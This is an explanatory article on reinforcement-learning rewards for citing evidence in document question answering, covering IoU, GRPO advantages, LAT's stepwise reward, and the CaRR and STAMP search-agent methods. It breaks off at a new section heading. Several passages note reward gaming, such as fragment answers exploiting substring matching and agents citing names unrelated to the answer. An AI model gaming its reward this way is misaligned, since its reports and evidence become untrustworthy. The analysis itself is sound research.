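# Stepwise attribution rewards for grounded reasoning: process rewards, outcome rewards and the choice of thresholds

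## What is grounded reasoning, and how does reinforcement learning train it?

Grounded reasoning is reasoning whose factual steps point to identifiable evidence in a source, such as a retrieved passage or a region of a scanned page. It matters most when people ask language models about contracts, accounts or medical papers and need to check where a figure came from. An attribution is the link from a statement to its supposed source. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to produce attributions. The model makes several attempts at a question, a scorer (a rule or a second model) rates them, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, but a stepwise attribution reward depends on the quality of the evidence behind each step.

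A model can answer correctly but cite the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, gives an example from a services contract. The question is what the Technical Lead and the Programmer will cost per hour in each extra year if the client takes every one-year extension. The answer is in a table headed "Contract Optional Years", with rates from $170 to $194 for the Technical Lead and from $147 to $167 for the Programmer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but cited a different pricing table, which has $145 where the right one has $170. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview gave the same rates and cited the right table. A grader who looks only at answers would give both models full marks, even though a lawyer who checked GPT-5.4's citation would find figures that contradict its answer.

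Models often give good answers without acceptable evidence. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, which newer releases have since overtaken, and graded both the answers and the evidence. GPT-5.4's answers earned an average grade of 87.1 on a 100-point scale, but only 59.0% of its responses paired a good answer with acceptable evidence. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the strongest open-weight model in the test, the figures were 72.3 and 22.5%. Imprecise boxes around the right element account for only 1% to 5% of each model's failures, while citations of the wrong page or element account for 35% to 52%. The rest are wrong answers. Some of the open models' deficit may come from blurry input, because their shorter context windows forced the testers to shrink the page images. When the testers halved the pixel count again, Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 22.5% to 11.8%.

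Training can narrow the gap. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's strict attributed accuracy, which measures the answer and evidence together, from 22.4 to 33.8.

### Measuring overlap between boxes

A document model usually cites a region as a bounding box, given by a page number and the coordinates of two opposite corners. The standard way to compare a cited box with a reference box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

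For example, on a page whose coordinates run from 0 to 1000 in each direction, the correct table stretches from (100, 100) to (500, 300), so it is 400 wide and 200 high, with an area of 80,000. The model's box is the same size but is too far right and too low, from (200, 150) to (600, 350). The two overlap from 200 to 500 across and from 150 to 300 down, an area of 300 × 150 = 45,000. Together they cover 80,000 + 80,000 − 45,000 = 115,000. The IoU is 45,000 / 115,000, or about 0.39.

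Many evaluations count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this box fails even though it covers 56% of the table. Two boxes of equal size have to share two thirds of their area to reach 0.5. The measure is strict so that a model can't score well by citing the whole page, which covers the table completely but scores 0.08. However, Ma and colleagues report that the human annotators of ViDoRe V3, another document benchmark, reached an IoU of only 0.50 with one another, because they differed over how much to enclose. *CiteVQA* avoids this problem by taking its reference boxes from a document parser, which draws nearly the same boundaries every time.

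### Rewards for the result and rewards for the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs. Given the question and what it has written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a question, including the reasoning, evidence and answer.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the intermediate steps. Some rewards are fixed rules, such as a comparison with a known answer, and others come from trained reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the trained models by their inputs and outputs. An outcome reward model takes the problem $p$ and the whole chain of steps $\tau$ and returns a single score, $R(p, \tau)$. A process reward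 model scores each step given the problem and the steps before it, $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$. A stepwise attribution reward is a process reward that scores each step on the evidence for it.

Early work on the distinction between process and outcome rewards used math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school problems and had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. Training on final-answer correctness alone produced about as many wrong answers as imitating human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). Among problems with a correct final answer, however, the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. The raters often disagreed, and the 12.4% figure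 could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both raters or only one had to flag an error, so its exact size deserves little weight. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems. The reward model they trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, and it beat a reward model trained on final answers at every number of candidate solutions tested. They used it only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solver with reinforcement learning.

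Research on citation developed over the same period. In 2022 Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with quotations from sources, and in 2023 Gao and colleagues published ALCE, which automatically checks whether the citations in generated text support its claims. Text attribution often cited only a whole document, so the reader had to search it for the relevant part. *Look as You Think* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined the two lines of work in a system called LAT, which cites a box on the page for each factual step and is rewarded for how well the boxes fit.

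### How GRPO turns scores into updates

LAT, like many current systems, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A raw reward is hard to learn from by itself, since a score of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, addresses this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same question.

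The procedure starts by sampling a group of $G$ rollouts for one question; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The scorer gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives this same advantage. The update adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, and the change grows with the size of the advantage. To keep the change small, the training objective clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage beyond a set margin in one round doesn't improve the objective further. A penalty term that grows as the policy moves away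 from a reference copy of itself also limits the change.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the contract question. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The combined reward adds 1 for citing the right table.

| Rollout | Answer | Cited table | Outcome reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
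| B | right | wrong | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | wrong | right | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

With the outcome reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Training therefore reinforces B's wrong citation as strongly as A's right one, and it makes C's right citation less likely. With the combined reward, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √(2/4) ≈ 0.71. Training now makes only A more likely and only D less likely. It no longer reinforces B's correct answer, because B's reward equals the group mean.

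Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between rewards when the scorer uses a continuous scale. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give exactly the same advantages, so a difference of 0.1, which may be only noise in the scorer, affects the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that question, so training stalls when hardly any rollout earns a reward.

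### What the reward measures and where the credit goes

A reward can measure the final result or the individual steps. Credit assignment is a separate problem, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines as working out which actions are responsible for a reward. With either kind of reward, an algorithm can assign credit to the whole rollout or to single steps.

The combined reward in the table measures a step by checking the citation, but it adds the result to the answer's score, so each rollout gets a single number. Rollout C's good citation and bad answer therefore share an advantage of zero. LAT compares every factual step with its cited region but keeps only the lowest similarity, so it also gives each rollout a single attribution score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied their step scores together, so ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a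 solution score of 0.60. All three methods score every relevant step, but the final number doesn't show which step was weak.

Uniform credit does more damage as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of one bad tool call on the third turn, GRPO penalises dozens of sound later actions as heavily as the bad call.

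Assigning credit to individual steps requires a change to the algorithm, which *DeepSeekMath* provides. Its process version pools the step rewards from all rollouts in the group and normalises them by the pool's mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps in the rollout. If a rollout has three steps with normalised rewards of +0.5, −1 and −1, tokens in the third step get −1, tokens in the second get −2, and tokens in the first get 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. The first step is penalised even though it was good. This is partly justified because an early step shapes what follows, but it means the formula does not reward each good citation on its own merits.

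Conversely, a reward can measure only the result while its credit is spread unevenly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, start from the ordinary GRPO advantage of a rollout, with no scorer grading individual steps. They then compare the probability the policy gave each token with the probability the same model gives it after seeing the correct solution. Where the two differ sharply, the policy has probably begun to go wrong. Those stretches receive less of the credit in a successful rollout and more of the penalty in a failed one. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for the step, using an uncertainty score to set the balance for each decision.

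### Resemblance, support and use

A reward for evidence also needs a definition of good evidence. A cited region may resemble the step it accompanies, it may support the step, or the model may have used it to arrive at the step. Any of these can be true without the others. Zhang warns against the related habit of combining plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution into one quantity called credit.

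Resemblance means that the cited region and the reasoning step have similar content. LAT measures it by cropping the region from the page and passing the crop and the step's text through a retriever, a model built to match queries with documents. The retriever turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. This method needs no human labels for the steps. However, resemblance is also the easiest property for wrong evidence to have. GPT-5.4's pricing table covered hourly rates in the same contract, so it would probably closely resemble the step it was meant to support.

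Support means that the content of the region gives good reason to accept the step. The wrong pricing table fails this test, and the language model judge in *CiteVQA* gave the citation 1 out of 5. Ma and colleagues checked their judges against human experts on 200 samples and found average scores within 0.16 points of the experts' on the five-point scale. That is reassuring for a benchmark, which reports averages, but it doesn't show that the judges are accurate on single rollouts, as a training reward has to be. IoU with a reference box approximates support, assuming that the box contains the evidence. It misses valid support when the same fact appears in two places in a document and the model cites the unlabeled one, so *CiteVQA* accepts a citation if either the overlap or the judge's score is high enough.

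A model uses a region if the region affects its answer. GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have memorized ten hourly rates from an obscure contract, so it almost certainly read the right table and then cited another. The opposite failure is harder to spot, because a model may recall an answer from its training data and then look for a region that agrees with it. The citation then supports the answer even though the model didn't rely on it. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by discarding every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without seeing a document.

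The direct way to test whether an answer depends on a region is to hide the region and see how the answer's probability changes. *DocAttriBench* (2026), another benchmark for document attribution, reports such a test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measuring the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. With only the evidence visible, the average rose slightly, by 0.061, so the evidence was sufficient. With only the evidence hidden, it fell by 0.914, which means (if the logarithms are natural ones) that the typical token became about 40% as probable as before. Hiding a random region of the same size, as a control, lowered it by 0.232, which shows that blanking out part of a page does some harm whatever was there.

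These regions came from the benchmark's own annotations, so the test shows that the annotations are good. Masking the regions a model cites for itself would help show whether the model used them, except when the document repeats the information. If a contract gives a rate twice and the model can read either copy, hiding one changes nothing, and the test wrongly suggests that the model ignored it. Ma and colleagues also masked elements one at a time to find the crucial evidence for each question, and they dropped questions where no single element was crucial. A benchmark can leave out such questions, but a reward has to score whatever documents the training set contains.

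## How does a stepwise attribution reward turn boxes and sentences into a number?

LAT's reward combines the retriever's similarity scores with checks on the answer, the final box and the output format. The calculation starts from the chain of steps and boxes that the model writes.

### The evidence chain

LAT receives a question $q$ and a set of page images $\mathcal{P}$, either one page or three. Liu and colleagues write its output as

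$$\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{A} = \phi(q, \mathcal{P})$$

where $\phi$ is the model and $\mathcal{R}$ is the list of reasoning steps $r_1, \dots, r_T$. The evidence chain $\mathcal{B}$ gives a page index $i_t$ and a box $B_t$ for each step. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the answer $a$ and the page and box that support it, which the model picks from the chain. Steps that only calculate or draw a conclusion don't need a box.

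In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is how many cases of group B streptococcal disease are estimated in Latin America. In the first step, the model finds a relevant figure and cites all of it, from (46, 38) to (546, 308). In the second, it cites the caption underneath. In the third, it narrows the citation to a small part of the pie chart, from (163, 215) to (239, 254), where the label for Latin America shows 24,000. It then answers "24,000" and gives the box around the whole figure as its evidence.

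The model writes each box as ordinary text, with four coordinates and a page number, so GRPO can make the digits of a good box more probable just as it does for any other tokens. The cropping and scoring happen outside the model, and only the final reward affects the update.

### Two stages of training

The training data come from three datasets of questions about page images, which Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built for *VISA*. Wiki-VISA has 87,000 training examples, which pair questions and human-annotated answers with screenshots of Wikipedia pages up to 3,920 pixels tall. Paper-VISA has 100,000 examples on single pages of biomedical papers. For each, Ma and colleagues drew a box around one element of the page and had a language model write a question and a short answer about its contents. FineWeb-VISA has 60,000 similar synthetic examples from educational web pages and is used only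 for training. Each example in the three datasets has a reference answer and one reference box, but no intermediate steps.

A model that rarely writes usable boxes gives GRPO few good rollouts to reinforce, so Liu and colleagues began with supervised training. They sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, to write evidence chains, with two examples to follow. They kept a chain only if its answer contained at least 80% of the words in the reference answer, then checked the remaining chains by hand and corrected misplaced boxes. About 30% remained. For single-page questions, this left 264 chains from Wiki-VISA, 271 from Paper-VISA and 108 from FineWeb-VISA. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate these chains over two passes through the data.

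The second stage was one pass of GRPO on about 5% of the question-answer pairs (4,676 from Wiki-VISA and 5,000 from Paper-VISA for single pages). The model made six attempts at each Wikipedia question and eight at each question about a paper. Training on one dataset took about 20 GPU hours. Liu and colleagues also trained a version called LAT-Full on all three datasets, which took about 48 GPU hours.

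For three-page questions, Liu and colleagues started from the trained single-page model and repeated both stages with multi-page examples. Two of the three pages are distractors that a retriever selected as relevant. In about a fifth of the questions, the page with the answer is missing, so the correct response is "No answer".

The second stage needs no labels for individual steps, but it uses the reference box for each answer, so LAT still depends on region labels, though far fewer. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* removes this requirement by having a judge model look at the cited crops.

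### Rewards for the answer, the final box and the format

The accuracy reward combines a match between strings with a count of shared words:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{EM}(a, a_{gt}) = 1] + \mathrm{Recall}(a, a_{gt})}{2}$$

Here $a_{gt}$ is the reference answer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. EM is a soft exact match, which holds if either answer is a substring of the other after normalization. Recall is the fraction of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains.

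Suppose the reference is "24,000 cases in Latin America" and the model writes "24,000 cases across Latin America". Neither string contains the other, so the first term is 0. Four of the five words in the reference match, so recall is 0.8 and the reward is 0.4. Liu and colleagues included recall to give such answers partial credit and keep the reward from becoming too sparse.

The substring rule can give a useless fragment a higher reward than the nearly complete answer. If the model answers only "America", the soft match holds and recall is 0.2, so the reward is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Ma and colleagues also used a substring rule to evaluate their models in *VISA*, but required the two answers to differ by no more than 20 characters, which would exclude this case.

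The grounding reward checks the final box $B_{ans}$ against the reference box $B_{gt}$:

$$R_{\text{ground}} = \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(B_{ans}, B_{gt}) > 0.5], \quad \text{provided the page is right}$$

This reward depends on both where the evidence is and how much the annotators chose to enclose. In the streptococcal example, the whole figure has an area of 500 × 270 = 135,000, and the part labelled Latin America has an area of 76 × 39 = 2,964. If the reference box surrounds the whole figure and the model gives the Latin America box as its final evidence, the IoU is 0.02 and the reward is 0, even though the model's box shows exactly where the number is.

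The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer each appear between the correct tags, and −1 otherwise. The total is a plain sum without weights:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{step}} + R_{\text{ground}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The highest possible total is 4, and the stepwise attribution reward $R_{\text{step}}$ contributes at most 1 of it.

### The reward for the steps

LAT compares steps with cropped regions using ColQwen2, a retriever specialized for document images. It scales the retriever's vectors to length 1 before taking their cosine similarity. In Liu and colleagues' diagram of the process, two example pairs score 0.46 and 0.52.

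With $K$ pairs of steps and crops in the rollout, the reward depends on two quantities:

$$S = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \cos\!\left(e_{\text{img}}^{(k)}, e_{\text{txt}}^{(k)}\right), \qquad I = \max_{i \ne j} \mathrm{IoU}(B_i, B_j)$$

$S$ is the similarity of the worst-matched pair, and $I$ is the largest overlap between any two boxes in the chain. The stepwise attribution reward is then

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[S \ge \tau] + \mathbb{1}[I \le \delta]}{2} \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} \ge \epsilon]$$

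Liu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, with $\tau = 0.3$ for similarity, $\delta = 0.5$ for overlap and $\epsilon = 0.4$ for accuracy. The accuracy factor is an outcome gate, so the step reward is zero if the answer isn't accurate enough, however good the evidence is. They chose 0.4, which corresponds to a recall of 0.8 without an exact match, because a manual check suggested that an answer needs about 80% of the reference's words to keep its meaning.

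The overlap condition is meant to stop a model from finding one box that matches well and citing it at every step. A chain can still narrow from a large box to a smaller one inside it. The small part of the pie chart, for example, lies entirely inside the figure's box, but their IoU is only 0.02. An inner box breaks the limit only if it fills more than half of the outer one. On questions with several pages, the formula as written would also count two boxes at the same position on different pages as duplicates, because it compares only coordinates, not page indices.

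The similarity calculation is less simple than the formula suggests. According to the model card for ViDoRe's *ColQwen2*, the retriever produces many vectors for each text or image, whereas LAT's formula has one vector for the crop and one for the step. Retrievers of this type normally use a score called late interaction, which Faysse and colleagues set out in *ColPali* (2024):

$$\mathrm{LI}(q, d) = \sum_{j} \max_{i} \left\langle E_q^{(j)}, E_d^{(i)} \right\rangle$$

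Each text vector $E_q^{(j)}$ is matched to the most similar page vector $E_d^{(i)}$, and the score is the sum of these similarities. The sum grows with the length of the text, so a fixed threshold of 0.3 would make little sense. To get a number on the scale of a cosine, one could divide the sum by the number of text vectors, or average each set of vectors and compare the two averages. LAT's published formulas don't specify which method to use.

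The two methods can give different scores. For example, a step might have two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a crop three, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both text vectors have a perfect match in the crop, so the averaged late-interaction score is 1. The average text vector is (0.5, 0.5) and the average crop vector is (0, 0.33), which gives a cosine of 0.71. The third crop vector, which matches nothing in the step, lowers the second score but not the first. More generally, irrelevant material in a larger crop dilutes the match between averaged vectors, but it doesn't lower the late-interaction score as long as the vectors for the rest of the crop stay the same.

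The retriever was trained on 127,460 pairs of queries and whole pages, but LAT uses it to compare statements with small pieces of a page. A given similarity score may therefore mean different things for a heading, a table and a slice of a pie chart.

### A worked example

Suppose a rollout has three steps with similarities of 0.62, 0.41 and 0.33. Its two most similar boxes have an IoU of 0.2, and its answer earns an accuracy reward of 0.4, like the answer with "across" above. The lowest similarity is at least 0.3, the overlap is at most 0.5 and the accuracy reward just reaches the gate, so the step reward is (1 + 1) / 2 × 1 = 1. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The totals assume that the final box and the format are always correct.

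| Case | Lowest similarity | Largest overlap | Accuracy reward | Step reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rollout | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Last similarity falls to 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| All three similarities fall to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Two boxes nearly coincide | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Answer is completely wrong | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

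The weakest step alone determines the similarity term. One step that narrowly misses the threshold lowers the reward as much as three steps with irrelevant evidence, and raising the best similarity from 0.62 to 0.95 would not increase the reward. Longer chains are also more likely to fail. If each step has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others, a three-step chain succeeds 73% of the time and a six-step chain 53%.

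A rollout with a good answer and distinct boxes gets at least 0.5 even if none of the boxes matches its step, so the similarity check controls only half a point out of a possible four. GRPO can still turn that half point into a large update. If one of four otherwise perfect rollouts has a single step with a similarity of 0.29, the totals of 4, 4, 4 and 3.5 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

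The whole rollout gets one number, so the penalty also applies to its well-supported steps, and no step gets its own credit or blame.

*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* also produces one number per rollout, but without cut-offs in the formula. A judge model reads the cited crops and gives three scores from 0 to 5, for the correctness of the answer ($a$), the relevance of the evidence ($e_{\text{rel}}$) and its coverage ($e_{\text{cov}}$). The reward is

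$$r = \frac{a}{5} \cdot \frac{e_{\text{rel}} + e_{\text{cov}}}{10}$$

A perfect answer with evidence scores of 4 and 3 gets a reward of 0.7. If the answer's score drops to 3, the same evidence gets 0.42. The reward for evidence therefore shrinks gradually as the answer gets worse, whereas in LAT a slightly worse answer can remove the whole step reward. But the judge scores all the citations together, so this reward is even less specific about individual steps than LAT's.

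### LAT against the untrained model and VISA-7B

Liu and colleagues compared LAT with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and with VISA-7B, which Ma and colleagues had trained by supervised learning on the full datasets to give an answer and a box without reasoning. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of correct answers by soft exact match. The second is the percentage of final boxes whose IoU with the reference box is above 0.5. The LAT figures are for versions trained separately on each dataset.

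| Test | Untrained model | VISA-7B | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-VISA, one page | 69.4 / 0.8 | 74.1 / 28.3 | 73.6 / 53.7 |
| Paper-VISA, one page | 43.8 / 2.9 | 49.6 / 62.2 | 45.4 / 49.9 |
| Wiki-VISA, three pages | 52.5 / 1.0 | 58.7 / 31.6 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| Paper-VISA, three pages | 37.2 / 5.6 | 54.1 / 65.6 | 51.2 / 46.9 |

On single pages, LAT's box accuracy is 44.6 percentage points higher than the untrained model's and its answer accuracy is 8.0 points higher, averaged over the four tests. The gains in the paper's abstract are slightly larger, 47.0 and 8.23, because they use the better of LAT and LAT-Full on each test.

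Whether LAT or VISA-7B places boxes more accurately depends on the type of document. VISA-7B does better on papers, by 62.2 to 49.9 on single pages, and LAT does better on Wikipedia, by 53.7 to 28.3. LAT comes respectably close on papers, given that it used about a twentieth as many question-answer pairs in its reinforcement learning. It also started from a newer model than VISA-7B, which is a version of Qwen2-VL.

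The large win on Wikipedia is doubtful. Liu and colleagues got 28.3% when they ran the public VISA-7B model, but in *VISA* Ma and colleagues had reported 54.2% for their 7-billion-parameter model on single Wikipedia pages, which would put it level with LAT. Ma and colleagues also reported a higher figure for papers, 68.2%. The two groups may have averaged differently, because Ma and colleagues gave equal weight to several types of content. Image size may also explain the gap, because VISA-7B writes absolute pixel coordinates, and Liu and colleagues kept images at their original resolution while Ma and colleagues had not. *DocAttriBench* reports a box score of 50.4 for VISA-7B on a filtered mixture of the two datasets, but this doesn't settle the matter because it pools papers and Wikipedia pages.

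For a better test of LAT's method, Liu and colleagues trained another model on the same subset with VISA's supervised approach. LAT did better on both answers and boxes on Wiki-VISA. They also tested each model on the dataset it hadn't seen. After training on papers, LAT placed 35.6% of boxes correctly on single Wikipedia pages, compared with 29.4% for the supervised model. After training on Wikipedia, LAT was slightly worse than the supervised model at placing boxes on papers (10.4% against 11.5%) but answered more questions correctly (43.6% against 36.9%). These comparisons measure the combined effect of reasoning, reinforcement learning and four rewards. Removing only the step reward lowered box accuracy on single pages by about four points.

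When the answer was missing, LAT correctly replied "No answer" in 84% of cases on Paper-VISA but only 46% on Wiki-VISA, which uses Wikipedia pages.

### What each stage adds

Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the supervised first stage on single pages from Paper-VISA. The table compares the result with their other scores on the same test. This time, the untrained model was prompted to write an evidence chain. The step score measures how well the steps match their cited regions.

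| Training | Correct answers (%) | Correct final boxes (%) | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised stage only | 44.7 | 27.0 | 13.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.9 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Both | 45.4 | 49.9 | 35.5 |

For the final box, each stage alone gives about half the improvement that the two give together, so a few hundred corrected examples helped about as much as reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. For the answers, either stage alone gives most of the improvement.

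The step score, by contrast, hardly rose in the supervised stage, and almost all of its gain came from reinforcement learning. This is expected, because Liu and colleagues calculate the score with the same retriever and 0.3 threshold as the reward. The gain shows that training raised the quantity it targeted, but it isn't independent evidence that the citations got better. A second training pass raised the step score by another 2.6 points and box accuracy by only 0.2.

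### Questions with one piece of evidence

The data limit what these results can show about reasoning in steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations in the VISA datasets are mostly single-hop, meaning the answer depends on one piece of evidence in one place. The steps in a chain lead the reader to that place and rarely combine facts from different parts of a document. In one example, the model has to add 204 male patients to 27 female ones, but both numbers are in the same small box.

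On a multi-hop question, one reference box could cover only part of the evidence. The grounding reward would then miss the rest, and the similarity score would be the only check on the other steps. Liu and colleagues propose training on datasets with explicit multi-hop chains, but they haven't tested LAT on any.

Some of the labels are also unreliable. *DocAttriBench* reports that a non-negligible share of the reference boxes in Paper-VISA are wrong. It also reports that some questions unnaturally mention the box, because the model that wrote them was shown a page with a box drawn on it. Where the reference box is wrong, the grounding reward penalizes a model for finding the right evidence. The test inputs are also short compared with real documents. LAT receives at most three pages at a time, while the PDFs used for evaluation in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without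 Coordinates or Region Labels* have a median length of 34 pages.

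## How can a reward tell which step found good evidence?

LAT lowers a rollout's reward when the evidence for any step is weak, but the reduction applies to the whole rollout. To reward or penalize the right step, developers need to know what evidence the answer requires and when the model found it. Most work on this problem concerns search agents, models that search the web repeatedly, read pages and then write an answer with citations. Each search or page visit is a separate action with its own results, so the steps are easy to tell apart. Developers also tend to generate the training questions from known chains of facts, which can serve as a list of the evidence to look for.

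### CaRR: a checklist for the whole rollout

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a training question that starts with a charity for three health organizations and leads through a hospital, a city, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road. The question asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained on outcomes alone recognized the road from the last few clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", but it never worked out that the city was Kingston, Ontario, and its reasoning suggested Ottawa. An agent trained with an evidence reward gave the same answer but also identified the charity, the hospital, the city and the bus station, with a citation for each. An outcome reward gives both rollouts the same score.

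The evidence reward, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), relies on a checklist. Before training, a language model splits each question into statements that each contain one fact, with placeholders for the unknown names. After a rollout, a judge model checks whether the final response names every hidden entity in a statement and whether the cited pages support the statement with those names filled in. A simple graph search then checks that the statement connects to the answer through other supported statements. The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all these checks:

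$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\text{statements identified, supported and connected}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Without the connection check, the agent learned to find names that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, was 44.0% without the check and 50.2% with it.

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward in an algorithm called C-GRPO:

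$$R = (1 - \alpha)\, R_{\text{out}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{out}}\, \hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric reward divided by the highest in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A correct rollout with half the best rubric score therefore gets 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and a wrong one gets 0. With a context of 128,000 tokens, C-GRPO beat outcome-only GRPO across four benchmarks by an average of 8.0 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

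When Zhang and colleagues removed the outcome gate and gave the rubric reward to every rollout, the smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard web-search questions in Chinese, fell from 24.7% to 14.0%. That was below the 16.6% it scored before any reinforcement learning. In groups with few correct rollouts, some wrong rollouts with decent evidence now had positive advantages. Because GRPO credits whole rollouts, training reinforced their wrong answers along with their good searches.

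### STAMP: tracing a citation to the search that found it

In an analysis of search agents, *STAMP* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) found that 7.0% of the steps in incorrect rollouts turned up useful evidence, while 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts turned up none. Giving every step in a rollout the same credit therefore reinforces many useless searches and discourages some useful ones.

STAMP uses the final citations to find the useful searches. Each training question comes with a graph of the hidden entities and the relations between them, and a judge model (GPT-5.1) checks whether each cited page supports one of these facts. A relation counts only if the cited pages also support the hidden entities it joins. Each supported fact earns a credit of 0.03, split equally among the pages that support it. STAMP gives each page's share to the action that first exposed the page's address. Finding the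 page again earns nothing, and no action can earn more than 0.10.

Adding these credits to the reward would defeat the purpose, because GRPO would sum them and spread the total over the rollout. Xu and colleagues instead change the advantage of each step. If $A_i$ is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage and $c_t$ the credit for step $t$, the new advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_i \left(1 + \mathrm{sign}(A_i)\, c_t\right)$$

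A step with a credit of 0.06 gets +1.06 in a rollout with an advantage of +1, and −0.94 in a rollout with an advantage of −1. Good searches in failed rollouts therefore still get a penalty, though a slightly smaller one, and the credit can never make a negative advantage positive.

STAMP raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three search benchmarks: from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp (which tests hard-to-find facts), from 30.8% to 36.3% on BrowseComp-ZH, and from 70.0% to 73.0% on xbench-DS. When Xu and colleagues credited every action that found a supporting page, instead of only the first, accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH was 31.1%, hardly better than with plain GRPO.

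These effects are large for an adjustment of at most 10%, and they disappear with small changes to the cap. Accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH was 29.1% with a cap of 0.05 instead of 0.10, and 27.7% with a cap of 0.15. Both are below plain GRPO, although one would expect a smaller version of a helpful adjustment to score between GRPO and the full version. Chance differences between training runs may well account for part of the gain.

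### EG-GRPO: comparing steps that start from the same knowledge

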